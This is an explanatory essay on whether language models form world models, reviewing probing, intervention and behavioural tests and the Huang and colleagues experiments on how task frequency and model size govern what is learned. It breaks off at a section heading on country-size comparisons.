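# When language models learn world models: easy tasks and emphasis in training data

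## What the claim says and how a world model is tested

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers disagree about what else the network learns by doing this. It may learn a world model, an internal representation of what the text describes, such as the position on a game board, and use it to compute its output. Or it may learn a large stock of shortcuts, rules that give right answers on much of the training text without representing what the text describes. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting.

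Small networks trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello carry a record of the board in their internal activations that researchers can read. Yet widely used chatbots, trained on vastly more text, have lost track of the pieces in a game of chess. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes a pawn moving illegally sideways across several squares, and presents chess as an example of these systems' inability to keep an up-to-date model of the world. How capable a single chatbot looks can also depend on how the problem is written. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Google's Gemini solved 80 to 86 per cent of small mazes when the text listed which cells adjoin, but only 16 to 34 per cent when the maze was presented as a visual grid.

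### Two unconditional readings, and a conditional one

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network that predicts text accurately is learning a world model, because text is "a projection of the world". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* as the clearest proponent of this view. The reasoning is that a network can predict text better if it represents the things in the world that affect what people write, so training rewards it for representing them. *Does AI Understand the World*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, extends the Othello result to language models in general. Its writer has "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world models too.

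Others think that prediction yields only surface statistics. Mitchell cites Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who thinks language models succeed by approximate retrieval from an enormous memorised store. Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning go further and argue that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that three simple quantities (how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context) account for up to 98 per cent of the variance in the probabilities that the tested models gave to words. This supports the surface-statistics view but does not settle the question, because a represented state may change a prediction only occasionally, and the remaining variance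 leaves room for that.

The debate is unresolved. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell reports, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still describes the debate as central to the field. Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* poses the question in its usual form, as a choice between the two. Both answers are about what prediction produces in general, and each has trouble explaining the other's best evidence. The lost chess pieces are hard to explain if prediction always forces a world model, and the Othello board is hard to explain if it never does.

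The conditional claim lies between these positions. It holds that a network forms a world model when the task is comparatively easy to learn or when training emphasises the task, and that otherwise the network tends to rely on shortcuts. The "or" is best taken as a trade-off, in which an easier task needs less emphasis. If the claim is right, we cannot generalise from Othello to language models as a whole, because success in one domain depends on how easy that domain was and how much training emphasised it.

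This claim does not come from any single author. Several findings support parts of it, but none tests all of it. Two of them concern easy tasks. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do neural networks learn world models?*, prove that networks with a preference for simple solutions recover the hidden variables behind their data when they learn several tasks together. *From Word to World* (2025) reports on language models that learn to predict how text-based environments change. A model with 1.5 billion parameters captured the core dynamics of structured environments, while open-ended ones took much more data and larger models. On emphasis in training data, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that small language models learned the correct method for a task only when examples of it exceeded a critical share of the training text. In the textbook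 *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) also conclude from a survey of the literature that the degree of intelligible structure inside these models varies across tasks and domains.

### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls it "surprisingly ambiguous". In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the scores its own attempts receive, it often means a separate component that predicts the results of actions. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT. The scale runs from a look-up table of memorised answers, through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets in motion), to a simulator that could show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use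 in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* corresponds to the map. They require only that a network represent the present state of a world, because they want criteria that an experimenter can check.

A toy world makes their definition easier to follow. A counter starts on square 1 of a line of four squares, numbered 1 to 4. The move on each turn is left, right or stay, and a move off either end is illegal. A network trained on lists of moves learns to predict the next one. The state of this world, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next, is the counter's current square.

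Li and colleagues write the world as w and the process that turns it into data as α, so the network's input is α(w). The early layers of the network, f₁, turn that input into activations. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g satisfies

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ is a simple map from the full world to a reduced description of it. For the counter, w is the game so far, α writes it out as a list of moves, φ(w) is the current square, and g might be a linear function (a weighted sum of activations) that gives the square. The word "simple" carries much of the weight. If g could be any function at all, every network would contain a world model of something, so the experimenter has to fix the permitted classes of functions beforehand. Where nobody can describe the world mathematically, φ can be a judgement that people make easily. The example that Li and colleagues give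 is a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute the state directly from the input. The counter fails this condition because its square equals 1 plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts, which a linear function can compute from the raw list of moves. A linear readout from the activations would therefore be little evidence of what the network had done. If a push against the end of the line were a legal move that left the counter where it was, plain addition would give wrong answers, and the example could meet the condition. The same worry applies to real text. Counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear model of geography, so a map of the world inside a language model may already have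 been in the data.

The model must also be *emergent*, meaning that the required output does not already contain it. If a network is trained to output the square, its representation of the square is not emergent. The model must also be *causal*, meaning that later layers use it. In the review network, holding the one neuron at a low value made the generated text negative, and holding it at a high value made the text positive. The neuron was only a partial cause because it did not determine the next letter. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete cause inside a system like ChatGPT.

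Two of their qualifications affect the conditional claim. First, they allow for *local* world models, which work on some inputs but not others, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones at best. Second, they accept approximate rather than exact equality, so a network may combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. The question is therefore often how much a network relies on a world model and how much on shortcuts.

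### Ease, emphasis and coverage

A task is easier when a network has to represent less to follow the true rule. We can measure this by counting the states (four for the short line, a hundred for a line of a hundred squares) or the features, which are the separate facts the right answer depends on. Zhang and colleagues use a related measure, the degree of a function, which is roughly the number of variables it combines at once. They also find that how well a network recovers the hidden variables is sensitive to its architecture, so ease depends partly on the network.

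Emphasis consists of how often the task appears in training and how much the training loss, the penalty for bad predictions, falls when the network follows the true rule instead of a shortcut. In reinforcement learning, the second part is how much the reward rises.

The counter shows that following a task's true rule can reduce the loss by very different amounts, even when the task is equally frequent in the training data. Suppose each move in the training games is picked at random from the legal moves, with equal probability. Over a long game, the counter then spends two fifths of its time on the end squares. A network that only matches the overall frequencies (30 per cent left, 40 per cent stay, 30 per cent right) has an average loss of about 1.57 bits per move. A network that tracks the square has a loss of about 1.35 bits, a reduction of 0.22. On a line of a hundred squares, the counter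 is at an end only 1.3 per cent of the time, and tracking the square reduces the loss by less than 0.01 bits per move.

Coverage is how much of the range of possible states the training data includes. A million games in which the counter never gets past square 3 would give many examples of the task but none of the right-hand wall. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) explains errors in trained simulators of environments, a different kind of world model, mainly by poor coverage, with false predictions concentrated in states the data rarely includes. Expert data can also be narrow. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher whose tests appear below, remarks in Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* that two computers playing Othello at random would in theory show every possible move, including the bad ones that champions avoid. Poor coverage can therefore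 lead to a poor result even on an easy, heavily emphasised task, and an experiment that changes the training data may change both coverage and emphasis.

### Four tests on a line of four squares

The obvious test is whether a network's predicted moves are legal. The table shows why that is too weak.

| Square | Legal next moves | "Left, left" | "Right, right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | illegal | legal |
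| 2 | left, stay, right | illegal | legal |
| 3 | left, stay, right | legal | illegal |
| 4 | left, stay | legal | illegal |

Squares 2 and 3 allow the same next moves. They differ only over two moves, because "left, left" takes the counter from square 3 to square 1 but would take it off the line from square 2. A network could therefore give the right set of next moves on both squares without representing the squares differently. Checking only the network's top-ranked move is an even weaker test, because a network that always ranks "stay" first would never break a rule.

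Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network which gives the correct set of legal next moves after *every* possible history has recovered all the rules of the system. But a network can be nearly correct and still be far from recovering them. In their example, a version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs high, until the board is full. A program that chooses a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are so seldom full.

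An experimenter runs the network on many games, records its activations after each move, and trains a simple function, called a probe, to predict the square from them. If the probe works on new games, the activations contain the square in accessible form. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, to see how much of the success doesn't depend on the network's training.

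A probe can mislead in two ways. If it is too powerful, it may compute the state itself instead of reading it from the activations. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, points out that a strong enough probe could reconstruct the board from activations that merely stored a compressed list of moves. Even a probe without this problem shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues describe a network in which one part of the activations holds the state and the later layers use only the other part. Something like this happens in practice. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that openly available language models had difficulty using new meanings defined in a prompt even when their activations encoded them.

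In an intervention, the experimenter changes the represented state and watches the output. For example, if a game ends on square 3, the experimenter can alter the activations until the probe gives square 4. If the network computes its moves from this representation, it should then stop predicting "right". But changing square 3 to square 2 should not change the predicted next move, and a careless experimenter might conclude that the representation has no effect. The difference appears only if the edit stays in force while the network processes a further "left", after which a second "left" should become illegal.

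A successful intervention is much stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the representation affects what the network does. The network may still use heuristics as well. A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues warn that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, may store the same information in several layers and use it at several, so editing one layer can leave the others unchanged. Failures are not rare. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found that in most of their chess networks the board extracted by a probe had no causal role in predicting the next token.

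Vafa and colleagues' 2024 sequence tests check which whole continuations a network accepts, without examining its internals. The tests are based on a classical theorem on formal languages by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, which implies that for any two distinct states of a minimal rule system, some continuation is allowed from one but not the other. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a small threshold, ε.

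*Compression* concerns histories that end in the same state. "Right" and "right, stay" both leave the counter on square 2, so the network should accept the same continuations after each. *Distinction* concerns histories that end in different states. "Right, right" leads to square 3 and "right" to square 2, so here the accepted continuations should differ, and differ in the correct places. Write T(q) for the continuations that are truly legal from state q, and A(h) for those that the network accepts after history h. Let B be the set of minimal continuations that separate the two true states, legal from the first and illegal from the second, with nothing shorter inside them that already does so. For squares 3 and 2 the shortest member of B is "left, left". Let B′ be the corresponding set according to the network. Then

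recall = |B ∩ (A(h₁) − A(h₂))| / |B|

precision = |B′ ∩ (T(q₁) − T(q₂))| / |B′|,

where the vertical bars count members and the minus sign removes one set from another. Recall is the share of real differences that the network respects, and precision is the share of its own differences that are real. For two histories ending in the same state no real difference exists, so compression uses precision alone, and a pair scores 1 if the network treats both histories alike and 0 if it does not.

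Both scores are necessary. A network that accepted every continuation after every history would score perfectly on compression but have zero distinction recall. If a network instead treated every history as leading to a different square, it would do badly on compression, however well it told different squares apart.

The tests require a world that experimenters can describe as a finite automaton, which is a finite list of states with fixed transitions. The results also depend on the threshold ε, which Vafa and colleagues set at 0.01 for their main results while checking other values. If a network gives the illegal move "right" a probability of 0.02 on square 4, that counts as an error when ε is 0.01 but not when it is 0.05. Balogh and Jelasity object that such a threshold is ad hoc. They instead use an opponent that picks legal moves to provoke an illegal reply from the network. One illegal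 reply proves that the network has not learned the rules perfectly. This method needs no threshold, but it cannot prove that a network has learned the rules, because a better opponent might have provoked an illegal reply.

Researchers also disagree about whether behavioural tests can, even in principle, establish a world model. Li and colleagues argue that good behaviour is not enough on its own. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a look-up table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the program had a model of the game. Such a table would also pass the sequence tests. The objection is weaker for large worlds, where no table could hold all the histories, but it still shows that these tests and the probe measure different things.

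The last test, the **inductive bias probe** (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*), examines how a network handles a new task. A small set of examples never determines a rule, so the learner must extrapolate, and the kind of rule it tends to adopt is its inductive bias. If a network has organised its knowledge around the square, its predictions on the new task should also depend on the square.

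For the counter the procedure runs as follows. Give each square a label, 0 or 1, at random: perhaps 0 for squares 1 and 3, and 1 for squares 2 and 4. Take a few histories, label each according to its final square, and fine-tune the network on them, which means training it a little further on this small dataset. Then record its answers for histories that it has not seen. Repeat with fresh random labels many times, starting each time from the original network. Write m(x) for the fine-tuned network's answer on history x, and s(x) for the square on which x ends. The two scores are

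R-IB = E[ 1{m(x) = m(x′)} | s(x) = s(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{m(x) = m(x′)} | s(x) ≠ s(x′) ].

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pairs of histories and over the invented tasks. R-IB measures whether the network *respects* state by giving the same answer to histories that end on the same square. D-IB measures whether it *distinguishes* state by giving different answers often enough when histories end on different squares. A network that answered 0 to everything would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. Without rescaling, even an ideal learner would reach only one half on D-IB in this example, because two different squares get the same random label half the time. The published tables use a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

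The method can also provide evidence of what a network has learned instead of the full state. Vafa and colleagues (2025) divide the D-IB pairs into those whose states allow the same next moves, like squares 2 and 3, and those whose states do not, like squares 1 and 3. If a network confuses the states in the first kind of pair more than those in the second, it is probably grouping histories by their legal next moves. They found this gap in every trained architecture they examined, as we would expect if next-move prediction rewards a network only for learning the parts of the state needed to predict the next move.

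This is the most demanding of the four tests, and a poor score needs careful interpretation because a network might use the square to predict moves but rely on a more accessible feature of the history after training on a few labelled examples. The fine-tuning procedure and the choice of invented tasks also affect the score, which is one reason to run the same tasks on an untrained network for comparison. Unlike the other three tests, this one measures whether the state is available as a basis for new learning, which is close to what people have in mind when they take success on one task as a sign of understanding.

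### How the claim could fail

If a task is called easy only after a model succeeds at it, the conditional claim fits every possible result and so explains none of them, and better tests cannot fix this. When a network is found to represent the Othello board, someone can say that Othello must be easy. When a chatbot loses track of the position in a chess game, the same person can say that chess must be hard, or that training did not emphasise it.

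To make the claim testable, researchers can measure ease and emphasis without looking at whether a network formed a world model. They can measure ease by counting states or features in the rules themselves. They can measure emphasis by reporting the share of training data devoted to the task and, separately, estimating how much the loss falls when a network follows the true rule. Evidence could then count against the claim. It would be in doubt if networks repeatedly failed to form a world model of a small world that training presented often, covered well and rewarded them for tracking. It would be equally in doubt if they formed one of a large, intricate world that appeared rarely and made little difference to the loss.

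The two conditions are hard to separate even with independent measurements. Lengthening the counter's line from two squares to five makes the task harder because there are more states to represent. It also cuts the gain from tracking the square from 0.50 bits per move to 0.17, by the same calculation as before. If networks do worse on the longer line, either the added difficulty or the smaller gain could be responsible. An experiment can separate the two better by holding the task fixed and varying only its share of the training data, or by holding the data fixed and varying the reward.

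Comparisons across domains are less precise because nobody has a common unit for comparing the number of states on a board with the number of streets in a city. Each case therefore needs an explanation of how ease and emphasis were measured, and a case should count for less if someone had to estimate them after the result was known.

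## Tasks planted in pretraining text at known rates

Nobody knows exactly how often chess positions or street directions occur in the text that large language models learn from. An experimenter can control the frequency by inventing a task that ordinary text does not contain and mixing examples into the training data at a chosen rate. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models of five sizes, comparing training runs that differed only in the rate. The study was designed to explain why large models learn things that small ones do not, but the same runs also test how much frequency matters when the task stays fixed.

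They also studied a much simpler network whose best solution they could calculate exactly. The calculation gives a rule for how ease, emphasis and size trade off.

### Ranking features by utility

The simple network learns many tasks at once, and each task fills a share π of the training data. To do a task correctly, the network has to compute several features of the input. Each feature has a strength λ, the amount the error on that task falls once the network represents the feature. A simple task has most of its strength in a few features, while a complex one spreads it over many. All the tasks share one hidden layer, which has room for N features.

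Leaving a feature out costs λ whenever its task comes up, and the task comes up in a share π of the examples. The average cost of leaving it out is therefore

u = πλ,

which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility. The network's total loss is the sum of the utilities of all the features it lacks. To make that sum as small as possible, a network with room for N features has to keep the N with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to. The full proof also shows that a network cannot do better by storing blends of features.

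Suppose task A fills 95 per cent of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Task B fills the other 5 per cent. The simple version of B has one feature of strength 1, and the complex version has four features of strength 1/4 each, so the total strength is the same. The table gives the utilities with B at 5 per cent and at 15 per cent.

| Feature | Utility with B at 5% | Utility with B at 15% |
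|---|---|---|
| A, 1st | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| A, 2nd | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| A, 3rd | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| A, 4th | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| A, 5th | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| A, 8th | 0.0148 | 0.0133 |
| A, 9th | 0.0117 | 0.0105 |
| Simple B, its only feature | 0.050 (ranks 5th) | 0.150 (ranks 3rd) |
| Complex B, each of four features | 0.0125 (rank 9th to 12th) | 0.0375 (rank 5th to 8th) |

When B makes up 5 per cent of the training data, a network with room for eight features learns all of the simple version of B and none of the complex version. It would learn the complex version if B's share rose to 15 per cent, or if the network had room for twelve features. A simpler task can therefore make up for a smaller share of the data, and a larger network can make up for either a harder task or a smaller share. As B's share rises, the eight-feature network learns the complex version gradually, picking up the first of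 its four features at about 5.9 per cent and the last at about 13.8 per cent.

Utility combines both parts of emphasis in one number. A task can make up all of the data and still have low utility. For example, with the counter on a line of a hundred squares, tracking which square the counter was on hardly reduced the loss.

Huang and colleagues checked the rule by training such networks on mixtures of 32 tasks. In a simplified version, where every task has a single feature of equal strength, the rule predicts that the tenth most common task needs a network with room for ten features, the eleventh needs eleven, and so on. The trained networks matched this prediction to within the spacing between the sizes tested. With many features per task, the errors were again close to the predicted values. Even after ten times more training, the error on tasks that did not fit stayed near that of a network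 that always guesses the average.

In further runs, the tasks also varied in complexity, from those that needed two features to capture 90 per cent of their strength to those that needed twelve. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. The model learned the third feature of the most complex task before some of the weaker features of more common tasks, as its utility predicted. The rarest task was always the most complex, so these runs are a good check on the rule but do not isolate the effect of complexity.

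The rule is exact only under the idealized assumptions that the network is linear, each example has a label identifying its task, and no two tasks share a feature. Tasks in real text overlap a great deal. A feature that served several tasks would gain utility from each, so a model could learn a rare task because a common one had already led it to learn most of the features the rare task needs.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

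The ranking describes the best solution for a network of a given size, but not how training reaches it. In one set of runs, the rarest task made up only 0.25 per cent of the examples, about two or three in a batch of 1,024. Updates for the other tasks can undo what the network learns from so few examples, especially if the rare task is then absent for many batches.

Training changes a network in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which a change to the network's weights would most reduce the error on the current batch of examples. Huang and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network of one hidden unit and two tasks. The common task needs the unit to point in one direction and the rare task needs it to point at right angles to that. An update for the rare task turns the unit a little way towards the rare direction, by an angle θ. Every update for the common task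 then turns it back, and after G of them the remaining angle is roughly

θ · e^(−2ηG),

where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, twenty common updates leave 67 per cent of what the rare example contributed, and two hundred leave less than 2 per cent. A second hidden unit removes the conflict. In a simulation where the common task supplied 90 per cent of the examples, one unit settled on each task and the rare task stayed learned.

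Larger networks have a further advantage. Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the strength of the updates that common tasks make to the shared layer, and this limit shrinks as the network captures more of those tasks' features. The updates become weak in a wide network, which soon captures nearly all of these features, but they continue in a narrow one, which never captures them all.

They also derive a threshold for keeping a rare feature. Its utility must exceed that of the weakest common feature in the network. In the example above, the weakest feature in an eight-feature network trained on task A has a utility of 0.0148. Each feature of the complex B has a utility of only 0.0125, so further training on A will erase it. In a nine-feature network, the weakest feature has a utility of 0.0117, so one of B's features can displace it. This agrees with the ranking, in which B's features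 start in ninth place.

A test of this account withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so that the task's overall share stayed the same. With longer gaps, networks retained less of the rare task at the end of training. This decline was much steeper in narrow networks, which learned the task briefly after each batch and then lost almost all of it. Wide networks retained enough from one batch to build on it at the next. The effect of a task's frequency can therefore depend on how its examples are spaced, as well as on its average share of the data.

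### Two invented tasks in language-model training

Huang and colleagues trained five versions of OLMo, an openly published family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The versions are labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B after their approximate number of parameters, the adjustable weights in a network. They differ mainly in width, from 64 hidden dimensions in the smallest to 4,096 in the largest. Training used up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public text collection, over about 50,000 batches.

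Both invented tasks use 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, each assigned a value from 0 to 99 that never appears in the examples. In the comparison task, an example consists of two of these tokens followed by a third that stands for true or false, depending on whether the first value is smaller than the second, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" means true. In modular addition, the third token's value is the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and Huang and colleagues kept half of them out of training to see whether a model had learned the rule or only memorised examples.

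They inserted the examples at the start of ordinary training sequences, at rates from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which they describe as roughly a thousand examples per batch down to one every ten batches. The low end is easier to convert. A batch in the comparison runs holds about 4.2 million tokens, so one example per batch is a rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate a full run contains about 50,000 examples, or ten for each of the 5,000 training pairs. At the lowest rate it contains only about 5,000, so pairs appear less often and, with random sampling, more than a third would not appear at all.

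Larger models learned the low-rate tasks much better than smaller ones and also answered correctly on pairs absent from training. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, the published grids of results show success almost exclusively in the larger models at higher rates. On modular addition, only the larger models that were trained on the task often enough showed grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly.

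In the appendix, Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary web text, to compare models at the same level of general progress. At rates between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ (about ten to a hundred examples per batch), models of every size followed roughly the same curve. Larger models needed less data to reach a given point on the curve, but size did not change what they learned along the way. At one example per batch, the curves separated, with the smaller models levelling off one after another, each at a different loss, while the larger ones continued to improve. Larger models also did better at this rate when every size had the same computing budget.

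With a tenfold change in frequency, model size went from affecting only how fast a model learned to limiting what it learned. A developer who wants a small model to learn a particular skill may therefore do better to add more examples of it to the training data than to build a larger model, which is the practical lesson The Decoder draws. The same pattern appeared in small models that learned the correct way to compare countries only when the share of task examples was above a critical level.

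The planted rates could have been unrealistic, so Huang and colleagues looked for two similar tasks in the ordinary text. One was to complete "it has increased from X to" with a number larger than X, and the other was to add two numbers below 100. They searched the corpus to estimate a minimum frequency for each. Across these two tasks and the planted one, the models learned the more frequent tasks earlier.

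In a repeat of the spacing experiment, models received one comparison example in every batch, or ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to a hundred in every hundredth, so the total was always the same. Small gaps made almost no difference, but large gaps left the models with a higher loss on the task.

The evidence that interference causes this is weaker. For three of the models, Huang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would most improve the comparison task. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. In the 1B model the average was practically zero, with a spread of 0.02, so ordinary text hardly disturbed the relevant neurons. In the 20M model it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text pushed those neurons erratically from batch to batch. This is what we would expect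 if interference were the cause. But the measurement covers one task and only the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients, and it does not show that reducing the disturbance would have let the small model learn.

### The order and the circle inside the models

The comparison task describes a very small world whose state is an ordering of 100 tokens. The training text shows this order only through individual comparisons. A model could memorise the pairs it has seen, but it needs something like the order itself to answer new ones.

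Huang and colleagues looked for the order in a model that had learned the task. They found a single direction in the first layer's activations that appeared to encode each token's place in the order. To test this, they copied the value along this direction from one example into another and checked whether the model gave the answer the order now required. It did so in 96 per cent of cases. If the pairs of examples were random, the swap would often leave the right answer unchanged, so an edit with no effect would have scored about two thirds. Even against that baseline, 96 per cent is strong evidence that the model used the order to compute its answers.

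The order also meets most of the criteria that Li and colleagues set for a world model. It is emergent, because the model only has to output true or false, and the intervention shows that it is causal. Without the intervention, a linear probe would have been weak evidence, because a linear function of a hundred token identities can reproduce any order. To compare models, Huang and colleagues used a linear readout limited to the fifty main directions of variation in the activations. The order was easier to read in larger models and in those trained at higher rates, and models in which it was present tended to be accurate on new pairs.

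Huang and colleagues looked for signs that the models did modular addition by representing numbers as positions on a circle. Adding 2 to 99 modulo 100 gives 1, like a clock hand passing 12, so a network can add by combining rotations. It can do this with Fourier modes, which are waves that go round the circle a whole number of times. Huang and colleagues grouped the activations by the correct answer and counted a mode as present in a layer if it accounted for more than twice the variance it would have if every frequency had an equal share. Larger models and higher task rates produced more modes. They only counted the modes and relied on earlier studies for evidence that networks use them to add, so the evidence for a causal role is weaker than in the comparison task.

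These runs are good evidence for the frequency part of the conditional claim. A model of a given size formed an internal order when a task was common enough, but not when the same task was too rare. The runs are much weaker evidence about ease. The language-model runs vary only frequency, because Huang and colleagues considered the complexity of a natural task too difficult to define. Addition is arguably harder than comparison, but the two tasks also differ in the number of possible answers and the length of the training sequences, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of difficulty.

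We cannot carry the rates over to other domains either. An order of 100 tokens is fixed, but a model following a chess game has to update its record of the position after every move. The planted tasks are also unrelated to the rest of the training text, so a model gets no help with them from other subjects. Even the idea of room for N features is hard to transfer. The Decoder mentions a separate account of scaling from a team at MIT, in which models store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. If that is right, the number of features a language model can hold cannot be read from its width.

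Huang and colleagues are cautious about size as well. They argue from the standard formula for how a language model's loss depends on its size N and its amount of training data D:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, so a small model has a minimum loss that more data cannot reduce. A large enough model can get below that minimum with finite data. But this formula was fitted to measured losses and may not hold in the limit, and it does not identify which tasks the small model will fail to learn. Huang and colleagues present interference as one of several explanations, including differences in what networks can represent and how efficiently they use data. They did not test very large models or models trained for much longer than usual.

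### Do simpler skills come first in ordinary training?

If ease matters as the utility rule implies, models trained on ordinary text should tend to learn simple skills before complex ones. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this without planting any tasks in the training text. The researchers gave 91 short tasks to copies of existing models saved at different points in training. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple operations, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into upper case. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The paper counts nine models, but its table of results lists ten.

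They recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task, then compared the order of the tasks between models. With the threshold at 80 per cent, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came early in every model, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation. Multi-step problems and many of the combined tasks came towards the end.

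In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of the two simple tasks it was built from. It appeared before one of them in 19 cases and before both in three. All three involved picking out a first letter. A model may therefore not need to learn a task's apparent components first, since it can answer the combined question in some other way.

The agreement between models also depends on how we define learning. When Liu and colleagues recorded when a model reached half or four fifths of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50 respectively, and was close to zero for some pairs. They suggest that a weak model can reach a fraction of its own low maximum without being able to do the task usefully. That is a reasonable defence of the fixed threshold, but it limits the finding to the order in which models become competent at tasks, and the finding does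 not extend to the shape of their learning curves.

A larger problem for the conditional claim is that Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each skill occurs in the training text. Copying is simple, but repetition is also very common in text. Scores on tasks that involved spelling a word backwards mostly stayed near zero throughout training. Reversal is easy for a person with a pencil, but it is rare in ordinary text and hard for a model that receives words as whole tokens instead of letters. Either its rarity or its difficulty for the model could explain the low scores.

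One comparison suggests that ease affects the order in which models learn skills. Amber and Crystal are the same size, but Amber was trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more computer code. Their orders correlated at 0.87, and we might expect less agreement if frequency alone set the order. However, copying may well be more common than translation in both mixtures, in which case frequency would predict the same order too. Several of the models have public training data, so researchers could count how often the skills occur and compare tasks of similar frequency but different complexity. Counting is difficult because the same task can appear in text in many forms, which is why Huang and colleagues planted their own tasks instead.

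## Comparing countries by size: shortcuts first, then the method

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, by Yik Siu Chan and colleagues, follows how language models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The right answer depends on the two countries' areas, which anyone can look up. A computer can also count how often each country's name occurs in the training text, which is easier than counting how often a skill does. Chan and colleagues could therefore track what a model's answers depended on as training went on. They could also change how common the question and each country were.

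### Three strategies and how to tell them apart

A model that knows nothing about areas can still answer by naming the country that appears more often in its training text, or by always naming the country in a fixed position in the question, such as the first. The training text of OLMo-2, a later generation of the OLMo models, mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil is about fifteen times larger. When the question mentions France first, a model could answer "France" for either reason. Reversing the order distinguishes the two shortcuts, because only the frequency shortcut would still give "France".

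| Strategy | "France and Brazil" | "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country with more mentions | France | France |
| Name the first country | France | Brazil |
| Compare the areas | Brazil | Brazil |

Chan and colleagues gave each model every pair in both orders, at many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). At each checkpoint they fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a choice between two options. Here it predicts the language model's answer, whether right or wrong:

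P(model names country 1) = σ(b + w₁ log(c₁/c₂) + w₂ log(a₁/a₂)).

The counts c₁ and c₂ are the number of times each country has been mentioned so far in training, a₁ and a₂ are the countries' areas, and σ turns any number into a probability. The larger w₁ is, the more strongly the answers depend on mentions, and w₂ does the same for area. Every country comes first as often as it comes second, so the constant b captures a preference for one position. Chan and colleagues also tried other features, including population and economic output as stand-ins for area, but these three gave the best fit.

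The researchers measured how much a strategy matters by removing its feature from the regression and recording how far accuracy fell, which they call the drop-one accuracy. Mentions and area are correlated (r = 0.62 on log scales), which limits how far accuracy can fall when area is removed. If both were normally distributed on those scales, the country with more mentions would be the larger one in about 71 per cent of pairs. A regression without area could then still predict about 71 per cent of the answers of a model that always compared areas correctly, so the drop-one accuracy for area would be at most about 29 percentage points even for that model.

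### How much task data the small models needed

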